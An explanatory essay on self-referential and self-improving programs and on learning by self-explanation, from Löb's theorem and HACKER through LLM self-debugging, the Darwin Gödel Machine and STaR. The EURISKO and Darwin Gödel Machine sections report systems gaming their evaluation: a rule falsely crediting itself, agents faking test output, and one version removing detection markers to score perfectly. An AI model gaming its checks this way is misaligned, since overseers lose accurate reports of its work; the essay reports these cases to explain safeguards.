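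FOL's general theory of theories, META, is one of the theories it describes. Weyhrauch gave META a name for itself and attached that name to the actual data structure, so that META could apply its rules to its own facts. As a result, if someone asks META twice for the largest step number in its own proof, the answers differ, because the first answer adds to the proof. Weyhrauch concluded that such systems need a new idea of what counts as a valid rule of inference, and he left META's soundness for later work.

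### What Gödel's and Löb's theorems forbid

Two theorems of logic limit a system's ability to prove that its own proofs are trustworthy. They apply to any formal system T that is consistent (it never proves a contradiction), contains basic arithmetic, and has axioms that a program can recognise. In such a system, people can express "T proves A" as a statement about numbers by encoding formulas and proofs as numbers.

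Kurt Gödel's second incompleteness theorem (1931) shows that a consistent formal theory T cannot prove its own consistency if it includes enough arithmetic and its axioms can be listed by an algorithm. Martin Löb's theorem (1955) is more general. If T proves the statement "if T proves A, then A", then T proves A. So T can prove that a proof of A in T would guarantee A only when T already proves A.

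The proof of Löb's theorem uses a sentence L that refers to itself, much as the two-line Python program contains its own text. In the following steps, "provable" means provable in T, and T can prove every line:

```
1  L is equivalent to "if L is provable, then A".
2  If L is provable, then A is provable.
3  If A is provable, then A.             (assumption)
4  If L is provable, then A.             (from 2 and 3)
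5  L                                     (from 1 and 4)
6  L is provable.                        (from 5)
7  A                                     (from 4 and 6)
```

To see why line 2 holds, suppose there is a proof of L. By line 1, T also proves "if L is provable, then A". The proof of L can be checked in T, so T proves that L is provable. Together, these give a proof of A.

Gödel's second incompleteness theorem follows from Löb's theorem when A is the false statement 0 = 1. Because 0 = 1 is false, "if 0 = 1 is provable, then 0 = 1" is equivalent to "T does not prove 0 = 1", which means that T is consistent. If T could prove this, it would also prove 0 = 1 and so be inconsistent.

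So a consistent system of this kind cannot prove that everything it proves is true. If META had enough arithmetic and could prove, for every formula, "if META proves this, then it is true", it would prove every formula, including false ones. FOL's step from "'n = 5' is a theorem" to n = 5 is more limited. It moves from a theory about arithmetic proofs to arithmetic itself, and it applies to a formula that has already passed a test.

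The theorems still allow proofs about particular programs. Using only ordinary arithmetic, T can prove that Euclid's algorithm works for every pair of numbers, without proving anything about its own soundness. T can also check any given proof line by line. It may even be able to prove that a proof-checking program follows T's rules exactly, which is different from proving that the rules lead only to truths.

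A stronger system can prove a weaker one consistent. In 2006 John Harrison used his proof assistant HOL Light to prove that its own logic is consistent without one of its axioms. He then added a new axiom and proved the full logic consistent. Someone who doubts HOL Light's logic has no less reason to doubt the stronger version, so the second proof will not settle philosophical doubts about the axioms, but it can still reveal mistakes in how people formulated the rules.

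Even if T could prove its own consistency, the proof would offer little reassurance, because an inconsistent system can prove anything, including its own consistency. In practice, people trust a proof assistant for other reasons, such as long use, a small and well-understood core, or an independent program that checks the same proofs. A program that rewrites itself only when it can prove the change is safe can't rely on these reasons as easily, because it may also have to show that its successor's proofs are trustworthy.

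## Using self-description to find and repair faults

When the argument for a procedure fails on some input, the step that fails often shows where the fault is. Here is a version of Euclid's algorithm that uses subtraction:

```
Repeat   while x and y differ, subtract the smaller
         from the larger
Result   x
```

Given 252 and 198, the program outputs 18. Given 5 and 0, it never stops, because taking 0 from 5 leaves 5. The trace shows the same pair repeating, so someone who had only the trace might add a rule to stop when nothing changes and output x. That works for 5 and 0, but for 0 and 5 the changed program outputs 0, which is wrong.

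The argument that the loop stops leads to a better repair. Each step subtracts a number above 0, so the sum of x and y falls, and like the remainders in the division version it cannot fall forever. With 5 and 0, the step subtracts 0 and the sum stays at 5. If neither input is negative, the argument can fail only in this way, so the repair has to cover pairs that contain a 0 and can leave all other pairs alone. The argument about common divisors then supplies the right output. Every number divides 0, so the greatest common divisor of 5 and 0 is 5, and the program should output the other number whenever one of them is 0. (If both are 0, no common divisor is the greatest, and the programmer has to choose an output.)

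A person did all the reasoning in this repair. From the early 1970s, researchers tried to get programs to do this kind of reasoning by storing each piece of code with its purpose.

### HACKER and its annotated plans

HACKER, a program by Gerald Sussman at MIT, wrote and repaired programs that moved toy blocks with a simulated hand. In *Progress Report -- Teaching of Procedures*, Sussman (1973) argued that writing a new program is much like debugging an old one, because programmers usually start with a program that almost does the job.

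The hand can lift a block only if nothing is on top of it. HACKER starts with one short program, which in simpler words is:

```
To get X on Y
   NEEDS   X has a clear top, and Y has space for X
   DO      put X on Y
```

HACKER can read the NEEDS line, even though it is a comment. Suppose block C is on A, and the task is to put A on B. The move fails with an error about an unsatisfied prerequisite. HACKER goes back to the NEEDS line, finds that A does not have a clear top, and adds code before the move to clear it. It also adds a comment recording that the new code prepares for the move. The routine HACKER writes to clear A is general, so it also works on taller piles.

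A harder fault appears when the task is to build a tower with A on B and B on C. HACKER's first attempt puts A on B and then tries to put B on C. To lift B, the hand must take A off, but the program has marked "A on B" as a result to protect, so the move causes an error. HACKER then traces the purpose of each step, starting with the removal of A. A must be removed to clear B, and B must be clear before it can be moved, so no other way of moving B would help. The conflict exists only because the program put A on B first, so HACKER swaps the two steps, and the new program builds the tower.

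Sussman also wanted HACKER to detect faults that cause no error. If A and B both have to go on C, the hand puts A in the middle, which leaves no space for B, so it then pushes A to one side. The result is correct, but A has moved twice with nothing else moving in between, so it should have gone to the side in the first place. HACKER traces the two moves to the steps that caused them and changes the first step. Besides saving time, this avoids having to push A aside when it already has another block on top, which would be much harder.

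Doyle's *A Model for Deliberation, Action, and Introspection* (1980) lists HACKER's five types of bug. The tower has a "prerequisite clobbers brother goal" bug, in which preparing for one step undoes the result of another. In three other types, a prerequisite is missing, two prerequisites of the same step interfere, or one strategy produces information that would have let an earlier, failed one succeed. The fifth type covers all other bugs. HACKER classified a bug by checking facts about the run, such as whether the missing condition had been true earlier, and then looked up a patch for that type.

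Sussman's progress report described the tower repair before he had coded the debugging knowledge needed for it. *A Computational Model of Skill Acquisition* (Sussman, 1973) describes the finished system, HACKER. It kept working procedures in a library indexed by the kind of problem they solved, so its performance improved with practice.

Other debugging programs of the time relied on different descriptions. Ira Goldstein's MYCROFT compared a drawing program with a description of the intended picture, and Gregory Ruth's analyser tried to recognise a standard sorting method in a beginner's code. Miller (1975) contrasts both with HACKER in *The Evolution of Procedural Knowledge*, and thought a powerful debugger would need several such descriptions. For instance, HACKER could use its annotations to find a step that defeated its purpose, but not a purpose that was wrong to begin with.

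### TEIRESIAS and the missing rule

HACKER's world had a few rules of physics, and Sussman could write them all down. Nobody could do that for medicine, so Randall Davis designed TEIRESIAS to leave the medical judgment to an expert. When MYCIN reached a wrong conclusion, the expert used the WHY and HOW explanations to trace it to a wrong or missing rule, then typed a correction in restricted English.

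TEIRESIAS used models of the existing rules to help write the new one. It built these models by recording which conditions tended to occur together in the rules about a given subject. In one of Davis's examples, the expert's new rule about the category of an organism mentioned the site of the culture and the type of infection. Most existing rules that mentioned both also mentioned how the organism had entered the body, so the program pointed this out and offered to add the condition. It could then rerun the original case to check that the new rule had corrected the conclusion.

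These models record what the rules usually look like, but not why. They can draw attention to a condition that may be missing, but the expert still has to decide whether it matters in this case. Because the models come from the existing rules, they would also encourage an expert to repeat any omission those rules shared. Davis limited the repairs to MYCIN's knowledge and assumed that the interpreter applying it was sound.

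### Doyle's single language

By 1980 Doyle had designed SEAN, a program in which any part could in principle be repaired. It described its beliefs, desires, intentions and skills in a single logical language, which included a name for the program itself. It also recorded the reason for each of these attitudes, meaning the inference step that had produced it. The program could later reject a reason by supplying a reason against it, and it would drop any belief left without a valid reason.

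To repair a skill in this design, the program first recovers the plan behind it, because a practised skill runs as fast code that no longer shows its purposes. It then works through the plan symbolically, using the description of what each step should do instead of running the step, until it reaches a contradiction. It classifies the fault, chooses a change, and turns the corrected plan back into fast code. Doyle reworked HACKER in these terms and noted that HACKER had "painfully sifted" its information from the records of a running program, whereas his own design would already hold it explicitly.

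Doyle guessed that keeping all these records might increase the space a program needed about 100 times, but argued that a program without them would need even more resources. It would have to search blindly, and the work of a blind search grows exponentially with the size of the problem, while the factor of 100 stays fixed.

Doyle had tested several parts of the design but had no complete working version, so the argument remained untested on a whole system. His earlier programs had used a quarter of an hour of processor time on trivial problems, and he expected to need machines a thousand times larger. He also had no large body of encoded facts about anything except the program itself, so the program could have described its own plans in detail but would have had little information about the world in which they had to work.

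### EURISKO's false credit

Douglas Lenat's EURISKO, a working program from the same period, changed its own rules of thumb. Lenat stored each rule as a record with separate entries for its conditions, actions, estimated worth and other properties, so one rule could inspect or modify another. With Lenat's guidance, EURISKO designed fleets that won the national championship of a spaceship battle game in 1981 and 1982.

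Lenat's "EURISKO: A Program That Learns New Heuristics and Domain Concepts" (1983) describes a new rule whose worth quickly rose almost to the maximum. When Lenat examined the rule, he found that it added its own name to the list of discoverers after other rules made valuable discoveries. EURISKO used this list to assign credit to rules, so a false entry in its description of itself changed what it did next. In response, Lenat put a small amount of code where the program could not change it.

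In "Why AM and EURISKO Appear to Work" (1984), Lenat and John Seely Brown attributed much of the success of AM, EURISKO's predecessor, to the language in which it wrote its concepts. AM represented mathematical concepts as short pieces of Lisp, so a small random change to the code often produced another meaningful mathematical idea. The same kind of change to a long rule of thumb usually produced nonsense. Dividing the rules into many specialised entries made small changes more likely to make sense. Access to its own text is therefore of limited use to a program if small changes to that text rarely produce sensible changes in its behaviour.

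### Noticing, assessing and guiding

HACKER and Doyle's design needed detailed accounts of why each step was there. In *Logic, Self-awareness and Self-improvement* (2005), Michael Anderson and Donald Perlis of the University of Maryland proposed a loop that needs much less, in which a monitor detects that something is wrong, assesses the problem, and guides a response into place. One of their motivating cases is a driverless vehicle in a desert race that kept trying to drive through a fence it could not detect. An expectation of forward progress would at least have allowed the vehicle to register that it was stuck.

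The loop depends on such expectations. When an observation contradicts one, the system compares the mismatch with a list of known types and picks from the responses listed for that type. If nothing matches, it can ask for help, try something at random or give up. It also monitors its own repair attempts so that it doesn't get stuck on one that isn't working.

Anderson and Perlis tried the loop on a program that learned by trial and error to collect rewards from two opposite corners of an 8-by-8 grid. After 10,000 actions, they changed the rewards. Ordinary learners did worse after larger changes. A crude version of the loop, which made the learner start from scratch after three violated expectations, did better than ordinary learners when the change was large. A more careful version, which could also ignore the mismatch or explore a little more, did best overall, though less well on medium-sized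 changes.

They also added the loop to a system that took typed instructions about trains. Suppose a user types "Send the Boston train to New York", sees the wrong train leave, and types "No, send the Boston train to New York". The original system sent the same train again. The version with the loop kept a record of how it interpreted the first request, so it could identify its choice of train as the probable mistake and pick another train in Boston.

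The grid learner's monitor had expectations about rewards but no description of how the learner chose its moves. It could detect trouble but gave little help in locating the cause. Similarly, a time limit on the subtraction program would detect that the run on 5 and 0 was taking too long, without pointing to the 0.

### Explaining code before repairing it

Programmers sometimes find a bug by explaining their code aloud, line by line, to a colleague or a rubber duck. In "Teaching Large Language Models to Self-Debug" (2023), Xinyun Chen and colleagues tried this with language models. The model writes a program, explains it line by line, compares the explanation with the task, and writes a new version. If there are tests, it also receives their results.

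The experiments on MBPP, a set of short Python problems, help distinguish how much each of these two kinds of information is worth. The table gives the percentage of problems each model solved.

| Feedback | Codex | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.4 | 67.6 | 72.8 |
| Only that the code is wrong | 68.2 | 70.8 | 78.8 |
| Test results | 69.4 | 72.2 | 80.6 |
| Test results and own explanation | 69.8 | 74.2 | 80.4 |

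Most of the improvement came from learning that the code had failed. Explaining the code added 2 points for GPT-3.5 and made almost no difference for the other two models. On Spider, where models turn questions into database queries and no tests were available, explanation raised Codex's accuracy from 81.3% to 84.1%, but the other models gained about a point or less.

In "Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?" (2023), Theo Olausson and colleagues tested whether better explanations of faults lead to better repairs. They had human programmers explain what was wrong with 40 faulty programs that GPT-4 had written. GPT-4 then tried to repair each program using either its own explanation or a person's. It succeeded 33.3% of the time with its own explanations and 52.6% of the time with the human ones. Of 80 explanations from each source, 32 of GPT-4's and 7 of the human ones were inaccurate.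 Accurate explanations therefore help with repair, but GPT-4 often could not provide them.

Outside programming, a model may have no test for detecting its errors. In "Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet" (2023), Jie Huang and colleagues asked models to review their own answers to school mathematics problems. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one review and to 89.0% after two, because it changed more right answers to wrong ones than the reverse. Some earlier studies had reported gains when they used the correct answers to decide when the model should stop revising. When Huang and colleagues did the same, GPT-3.5's accuracy rose from 75.9% to 84.3%, but users who need a model's help don't normally have the correct answers.

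Later work has improved on this result but has not removed the problem. In "Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning", Aviral Kumar and colleagues (2024) rewarded a Gemini model for improving on its first attempt. Before this training, a second attempt at competition mathematics lowered the model's accuracy by 11.2 percentage points; afterwards, it raised accuracy by 4.4 points. The reward was based on known correct answers, but the trained model could review its work without them. Many models are now also trained at length to reason before they answer, and they can learn to check and revise their work during that training, so the figures for GPT-4 are a poor guide to them.

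Ken Tsui's "Self-Correction Bench" (2025) suggests that some models leave errors uncorrected even when they can recognise them. Tsui put the same mistake either in the user's message or in the model's own partly written answer. The 14 models, none of them trained for long reasoning, failed on average to correct 64.5% of the errors in their own answers that they could correct in the user's text. Adding the word "Wait" after the mistake removed most of this difference. The models seem to have lacked a trigger to start checking more than the ability to check. Anderson and Perlis's expectations address a similar part of the problem.

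Models can also write their own tests, but a wrong test can make a correct program look faulty. "Revisit Self-Debugging with Self-Generated Tests for Code Generation" (2025) reports that repairs based on the pass or fail results of such tests often made solutions to basic problems worse. Giving the model the intermediate values from running the program worked better, because those values are accurate even if the model expected the wrong output.

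### Proving a change or testing it

A program can use the same methods to change itself. In *Approaches and Assumptions of Self-Programming in Achieving Artificial General Intelligence*, Thórisson, Nivel and colleagues (2012) warn that this ability does not guarantee improvement, because a system that can rewrite itself also has more ways to go wrong. They distinguish designs that judge a new program before running it from designs that judge it by its results.

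Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, which he proposed in 2003, judges changes beforehand. Its axioms describe its hardware, its own starting code, what it can assume about its environment, and the reward it should maximise. While one part of the machine works on its task, another searches for proofs. It rewrites itself only if it can prove this about a proposed change:

```
u(make the change now) > u(keep searching)

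u = expected total reward over the machine's
    remaining lifetime
```

The right-hand side includes the chance of finding a better change later, so for a change to pass, the machine must prove that making it now is better than waiting, not just that it improves on the current program. The change can rewrite any of the machine's code, including the proof searcher.

The guarantee holds only if the axioms are true. If an axiom about the environment is false, the machine could prove that a harmful change is beneficial. Many useful changes may also have no proof, or none that the machine can find in time. Löb's theorem makes it hard for the machine to justify trusting a successor that reasons as it does. For ordinary software on a real computer, proving that a change will raise future reward is far harder than proving that Euclid's algorithm works. Schmidhuber and Bas Steunebrink later worked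 out parts of an implementation, but there is no published case of a full Gödel machine improving itself on a practical task.

The Darwin Gödel Machine tests each change to its own code instead of proving that the change will help. Jenny Zhang and colleagues introduced it in a 2025 paper of the same name. The system starts with a coding agent, which is a language model with a small program that lets it run commands and edit files. In each round, the system picks an agent from its archive, and a model reads the logs of that agent's failed tasks and suggests an improvement. The agent then edits its own code to make the improvement, and the system tests the new version. Versions that still work join the archive, including some that score lower than their parents, because a weak version may later lead to a strong one.

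After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0% of its tasks from SWE-bench, a benchmark of repairs to real software projects, compared with 20.0% for the first agent. On Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The changes included more precise editing tools, a record of earlier failed attempts, and a step that generates several solutions and picks one. The system did worse without the archive or when the agent that made the edits never improved.

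The best agent's reported score comes from the same SWE-bench tasks used to select it, which tends to make the score too high. You Wang and colleagues (2025) also found that 7.8% of the repairs the benchmark accepted failed the developers' full set of tests. "The SWE-Bench Illusion" (2025) reports that models could often name the faulty file from the problem description alone, but did so less well for projects outside the benchmark, which suggests that they had seen some of the material in training. Memorisation alone could not easily explain the rise from 20% to 50%, because the underlying model stayed the same, but some of the changes to the agent may suit the benchmark better than other work.

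Later systems have changed how the search works. *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (2025) found that an agent's own score only weakly predicted how well its descendants would do, so its system chooses agents by their descendants' results. Its best agent solved 61.4% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, the human-checked subset of SWE-bench, but it used a newer language model than the Darwin Gödel Machine, so the two systems' scores are not directly comparable. *Hyperagents* (2026) also lets the system rewrite the procedure that proposes changes, and applies the method to tasks other than coding. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, people had set parts of that procedure and the system could not change them.

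The original Gödel machine needs an accurate description of everything that affects whether a change will be an improvement, while the Darwin Gödel Machine needs only code it can edit and some idea of what to try next. The language model's diagnosis of a failure doesn't have to be right, because the system keeps or discards each change based on test results. The system has no usable description of its most important part, the language model, whose weights it never edits.

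Relying on tests in this way works only if the system cannot interfere with them. Some of the agents wrote text that looked like the output of tests they had never run, and later took it as evidence that their code worked. When Zhang and colleagues set the system to reduce such false reports, one version got a perfect score by removing the markers that the checking program used to detect them. EURISKO's rule had similarly raised its own worth by changing the record of who had discovered what. Lenat's remedy applies here as well, so the system must be unable to modify either the code that keeps the record or the code that checks it.

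## Learning by explaining to oneself

Self-explanation here means explaining an example, or one's own answer, to oneself in order to learn. Working out why a step is there may help a learner solve new problems. Psychologists have studied the effect of self-explanation on students since the 1980s. Some programs and language models also learn from explanations they produce, though perhaps not for the same reason.

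### From eight physics students to an experiment

Textbook examples usually show the steps of a solution but not the reasons for them. In one physics example, a block hangs by a string from a knot, which two other strings hold up. The solution balances the forces on the knot but gives no reason for choosing the knot instead of the block.

Chi, Bassok and colleagues (1989), in *Self-Explanations*, recorded eight students talking aloud as they studied this example and two others. None had taken a college physics course, but all had passed tests on the chapter's account of Newton's laws. The students then solved 19 problems, and the researchers split them by score into a better half, who averaged 82%, and a weaker half, who averaged 46%.

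While studying, the better students made about 16 comments per example that explained some of the physics, and the weaker students made about 4. For example, one explanation was that the forces on the knot must cancel, since otherwise it would move. Comments that only restated a line did not count. About a third of the better students' explanations drew on Newton's laws, while the weaker students' explanations seldom did, even though the two groups had described those laws equally well before they saw the examples.

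This study could not show that explaining caused the higher scores. The researchers compared two groups of four students, which they formed only after seeing the results. The better students also spent 13 minutes on each example, while the others spent 7. Chi and colleagues replied that longer study alone could not explain why the two groups used the time so differently. That is reasonable, but able students might both explain more and score higher without the explaining causing the higher scores.

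In *Eliciting Self-Explanations Improves Understanding* (1994), Chi, de Leeuw and colleagues tested whether explaining a text to oneself improves learning. They gave 24 eighth-graders, aged about 13, a 101-sentence passage on blood circulation. Fourteen explained each sentence aloud after reading it, while the other ten read the passage twice. Scores rose by 32 percentage points in the group that explained and by 22 in the other. On the harder questions, which required knowledge that the passage did not state, the gains were 22.6 and 12.5 points.

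One of these questions asked why a hole in the septum, the wall that divides the heart into two sides, would make the distribution of oxygen less efficient. The passage describes this division but doesn't explain its purpose. One student explained that the wall is there "so that the blood doesn't get mixed up", which is the fact needed to answer the question.

The students who explained took 2 hours and 5 minutes on average and the others 1 hour and 6 minutes, even though the second reading should have made study times roughly equal. At 22 points in the passage, the experimenters also asked the first group what a particular part of the system was for. Those questions may have directed students to material the test covered.

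Bielaczyc, Pirolli and Brown (1995) tested whether explaining material to oneself improves learning. Of 24 beginning programmers, they trained some to use the strategies of earlier successful students, and the trained group improved more than the others. But the training also covered how to monitor and plan one's studying, so explaining may not account for all of the extra improvement.

### How large the effect is

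A meta-analysis by Kiran Bisra and colleagues (2018) combined 69 comparisons, with 5,917 participants in total, and found an average effect of g = 0.55 in favor of self-explanation. Here g is the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the typical spread of scores within a group. If scores follow a bell curve, an effect of this size puts the average student who self-explained ahead of about 71% of the comparison group.

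The average hides some important variation. Clearing House Unterricht's *Self-explanation as a learning strategy* (2023) lists the results for different kinds of study, including these:

| Comparison | Effect (g) | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| With no added explanation | 0.67 | 41 |
| With an explanation supplied to the student | 0.35 | 6 |
| With another learning technique | 0.30 | 7 |
| Where the explainers had more time | 0.72 | 16 |
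| Where both groups had equal time | 0.41 | 5 |

Most early experiments compared explaining with no explanation at all. LearnLab's *Hausmann Study* points out that students in such experiments might have learned as much from being given the same explanations. In the second row, students who produced explanations still did better than students who received them, so this is unlikely to be the complete account. But the advantage was about half as large, and it rests on six comparisons.

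It is harder to tell how much of the benefit comes from the extra time that explaining takes. The effect was smaller when both groups had equal time than when their times differed, but the difference was not statistically significant, and 47 of the 69 comparisons did not report times. Katherine McEldoon and colleagues (2013) tested this directly by giving one group of children extra practice problems instead of prompts to explain. Explaining had only a modest advantage over the extra practice, and only on some measures.

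Prompts that asked students to work out the meaning of an idea had an average effect of 0.87, compared with 0.42 for prompts to justify a step or answer. Six comparisons from East Asia averaged 1.91, compared with 0.53 for North America, so a few unusual studies may have raised the overall figure. *Promoting self-explanation to improve mathematics learning* (Rittle-Johnson, Durkin and Loehr, 2017) found small to moderate gains on immediate tests, but much less evidence that the gains last or occur in ordinary classrooms.

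### When explaining does not help

The benefit of explaining to oneself depends on how accurate and complete the explanations are, according to *Learning from examples via self explanations* (2018). Deanna Kuhn and Jared Katz (2009) gave middle-school students a scientific reasoning task and asked some of them to explain why they expected each factor to affect the outcome. The students' predictions were often wrong, and those who had explained them were later worse at drawing conclusions from evidence than those who had only made predictions. Explaining a mistaken belief seems to have made it harder to notice evidence against it.

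In a 1995 study by Robert Siegler, some five-year-olds explained the correct answer to each problem, while others explained their own answer before learning whether it was right. Those who explained the correct answer went on to solve many more new problems than those who explained their own, who did no better than children who had explained nothing.

Correct explanations can also mislead learners when a rule has exceptions. In *The Hazards of Explanation*, Williams, Lombrozo and Rehder asked people to learn categories of objects and of people in which the obvious pattern did not always hold. Learners who explained why examples belonged to their categories tended to apply the pattern to every case and had more trouble learning the exceptions. In another experiment, preschool children who explained how a device worked were better at applying the same causal principle to a new task, but worse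 at remembering details such as the objects' colours.

Adults learning English as a second language gained little from explaining its grammar, which has many exceptions, to themselves. Ruth Wylie and colleagues found that learners who explained correct sentences could state the general rules better than those who only studied the sentences. However, they could not apply the rules any better, although they had spent much longer on the task.

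### Cascade and the missing rules

Several processes could have produced the gains in the physics study. VanLehn, Jones and Chi (1992), in *A Model of the Self-Explanation Effect*, built a program called Cascade to work out which would be sufficient. They first identified 62 physics rules that a student would need for 23 of the study's problems. Independent judges could find only 29 of these in the part of the textbook before the examples. Cascade started with those 29 and had to find others itself.

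A simulated good student tries to derive every line of an example from the rules it has. Suppose a string pulls a knot up and to the left. The example gives the horizontal part of this force a minus sign without comment, and Cascade, in this illustration, has no rule that produces one. It reaches an impasse and goes through these steps:

```
1  Look for another way to derive the line.
2  If there is none, try a rule that is too general:
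   the sign of one property often carries over to another.
3  Find a property that fits: the force lies nearest
   the negative half of the horizontal axis.
4  Make a narrower rule: the horizontal part of a force
   takes the sign of the half-axis nearest to it.
5  Keep the new rule if it completes the derivation.
```

One of the students had stopped at this minus sign. She looked through tables of trigonometric formulas without success, then decided the sign was there because the force pointed in the negative direction. VanLehn and colleagues cannot be sure how she reached this conclusion, but their account fits what she said. A student who only paraphrased the line would have had no reason to stop, because the words make sense without the missing rule.

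If the over-general rules also fail, Cascade accepts the line and stores it as a precedent. It does this with the choice of the knot as the body. None of the eight students could explain that choice, but when a later problem had three strings meeting at a knot, they looked back at the example and chose the knot again.

The program also stores which rule produced each quantity in an example. When it needs a similar quantity in a new problem, it tries that rule first. VanLehn and colleagues could switch off this reuse, or stop the program from explaining the examples at all:

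| Version of Cascade | Rules from examples | Correct rules from problems | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explains, then reuses derivations | 8 | 15 | 23 of 23 |
| Explains, without reusing them | 8 | 6 | 21 of 23 |
| Reads without explaining | 0 | 3 | 9 of 23 |

While solving problems, the full version learned 15 correct rules and the version that had only read the examples learned 3. VanLehn and colleagues had not expected this difference, because both versions solved problems by the same method. The derivations that the full version stored while explaining the examples kept it away from dead ends, so when it did get stuck, a rule was usually missing at that point and it could invent a correct one. Without these derivations, the program got stuck at dead ends and learned three false rules.

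Cascade also offers a simple explanation of why weaker students overestimate their understanding. In the 1989 study, 85% of their remarks about whether they understood were positive, compared with 53% for the better students. If a program doesn't try to derive a line, it can't get stuck on it, so it has no sign that it is missing anything.

The program's match with the students is weaker evidence than it looks, because VanLehn and colleagues designed the program after studying recordings of the same students. They also gave it a perfect memory for its derivations and 44 general rules, most of them about everyday pushes and pulls, to use when it reached an impasse. The experiments show that these processes could produce the effect, but other processes might produce it too.

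### Redescribing a skill that already works

Cascade learns new rules from failure. In *Beyond Modularity* (1992), the developmental psychologist Annette Karmiloff-Smith argued that children also learn about their own procedures after mastering them, through a process she called representational redescription. In her account, a child first acquires a skill as a procedure that runs as a whole and that the rest of the mind cannot use. The child then redescribes the knowledge in the procedure in a simpler form that other parts of the mind can use, although the child may not yet be conscious of it. Later redescriptions make the knowledge conscious and finally put it into words.

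Her best-known evidence came from work with Bärbel Inhelder in the 1970s, in which children balanced blocks on a narrow bar. Some blocks had a hidden weight at one end. Children of four or five often succeeded with all the blocks by moving each one until it felt balanced. Many children of six or seven placed every block at its middle. When a weighted block fell, they put it back at the middle, and some said it could not balance. Older children, like the youngest, could balance both kinds, and they could also take the weight into account.

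Karmiloff-Smith thought the middle group had formed a simple theory, that things balance in the middle, and had stopped paying attention to how the block felt. In her view, their performance got worse because they had redescribed what they knew. This resembles the later finding that explaining encourages people to apply a pattern despite its exceptions.

Karmiloff-Smith studied what redescription adds by asking children who could already draw a house or a person to draw one that could not exist. Younger children mostly changed the size or shape of a part, or left out something they normally drew near the end. Older children interrupted their usual sequence and added parts from other things, such as wings on a house. She took this to mean that the younger children could run their drawing procedure but not take it apart. Later experimenters found that younger children could make more of these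 changes after seeing an example, so some of them may have lacked the idea rather than the flexibility.

The theory is less specific than Cascade because it names the stages without defining exactly what operation turns a working procedure into a description of it, or what starts that operation. However, it covers learning without an impasse, which Cascade leaves out. For example, a child who balances every block meets no impasse but may still learn something general about balance.

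Both accounts also predict that prompting should help a child whose knowledge is still mostly in the procedure. Karen Pine and David Messer (2000) had children watch an adult balance beams. The children they asked to explain the adult's actions improved more than those who only watched.

### Learning from a proof that something is a cup

By the mid-1980s, computer scientists had their own method for learning from a single example by explaining it. Older learning programs usually compared many examples and looked for what they had in common. In explanation-based learning, a program uses what it already knows to prove that one example belongs to a category, then keeps a general version of the proof. Tom Mitchell, Richard Keller and Smadar Kedar-Cabelli described the method in "Explanation-Based Generalization" (1986), with a cup as one of their examples. In simpler words, the program starts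 with this:

```
Theory    A cup is stable, liftable and open.
          A thing with a flat bottom is stable.
          A light thing with a handle is liftable.
          A thing with a hollow that points up is open.
```

Example   Object 1 belongs to Edgar. It is red and light.
          It has a flat bottom, a handle, and a hollow
          that points up.
```

First, the program proves that Object 1 is a cup. Its flat bottom makes it stable, its lightness and handle make it liftable, and its hollow makes it open. The proof doesn't use the object's owner, Edgar, or its colour, red, so the program can ignore both. To rule them out by comparing examples, the program would also have needed to see a cup of another colour and a cup with another owner.

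Next it replaces Object 1 with a variable, X, wherever the proof does not depend on that particular object. The argument that 54 can replace 252 in Euclid's algorithm generalises in the same way, because it uses no fact peculiar to those two numbers. Conditions that the theory demands, such as the hollow pointing up, have to stay. Finally the program drops the intermediate steps and keeps a rule that mentions only features it can check directly:

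```
X is a cup if X is light and has a flat bottom, a handle,
and a hollow that points up.
```

The rule saves the work of building the proof again, but it is only as accurate as the theory. A light plastic bucket with a handle meets every condition, so the program would classify it as a cup, with a valid proof. A paper cup without a handle does not meet them all, and the program needs another fact about lifting before it can prove that the object is a cup.

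Thomas Dietterich pointed out in 1986 that a program of this kind learns nothing that its theory did not already imply. Given enough time, it could have classified the same objects before it was given an example. Cascade addresses this limit by inventing rules when it reaches an impasse. It can add a rule that does not follow from its existing physics rules, but the new rule may be false, unlike one validly proved from a true theory.

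### Why learned rules can slow a program down

If each new rule saves work, a program that learns more of them should get faster. In practice programs often became slower, because they had to check the conditions of every rule on every problem, including the many to which it did not apply. Steven Minton analysed this utility problem in the late 1980s with PRODIGY, a planning program that learned rules about which step to try next. He estimated the value of a rule as:

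```
utility = (average saving × how often the rule applies)
          − average cost of checking it
```

Suppose a rule saves 150 milliseconds when it applies, but applies at only 1 in 100 decisions and takes 2 milliseconds to check each time. Its utility is 1.5 − 2, or −0.5 milliseconds per decision, so the program is better off without it even though the rule is correct. PRODIGY measured these quantities as it worked and discarded rules with negative utility. It did better this way than when it kept every rule.

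Other researchers made the rules faster to check instead. Milind Tambe and colleagues restricted the form of the rules so that no single rule could take very long to check. Robert Doorenbos improved the matching method enough for programs to learn more than 100,000 rules without slowing down much. So the problem was partly one of engineering, but it also showed that a correct explanation is not necessarily worth remembering.

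### STaR: training a model on its own reasoning

Explanation-based learning needed a theory that somebody had written down in logic. A language model can write an explanation of almost anything, but nothing guarantees that the explanation is valid. Eric Zelikman and colleagues proposed in "STaR: Bootstrapping Reasoning With Reasoning" (2022) to use the final answer as a filter. STaR works on a set of questions with known answers:

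```
1  Show the model a few questions with written reasoning.
2  Have it write reasoning and an answer for every question.
3  If the answer is right, keep the text.
4  If it is wrong, give the model the right answer as a hint
   and have it write reasoning that leads there. Keep this
   text, without the hint, if it reaches the right answer.
5  Train the original model on everything kept.
6  Return to step 2 with the newly trained model.
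```

Without step 4, the model could learn only from questions it had already got right. After each round it can answer more questions, which supplies more text for the next round.

Zelikman and colleagues used GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights. On CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday situations, it scored 36.6% when it wrote reasoning after seeing a few examples, and 60.0% after training on the answers alone. After STaR training, it scored 68.8% without the hints and 72.5% with them, close to the 73.0% of a GPT-3 model, about thirty times larger, trained on answers alone. On school mathematics problems, STaR also did better than training on answers alone, but reached only 10.7%.

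The filter checks the answer and ignores the reasoning. With five options, a model that guesses is right one time in five, and STaR then trains it on whatever it wrote before the guess. Hints make this more likely, because a model that knows the answer can write a plausible argument for it without finding one that works. STaR's aim was better answers, so its success is no evidence that the text is a faithful account of how the model reached them. (Training a model to report accurately on itself needs a different test of success.)

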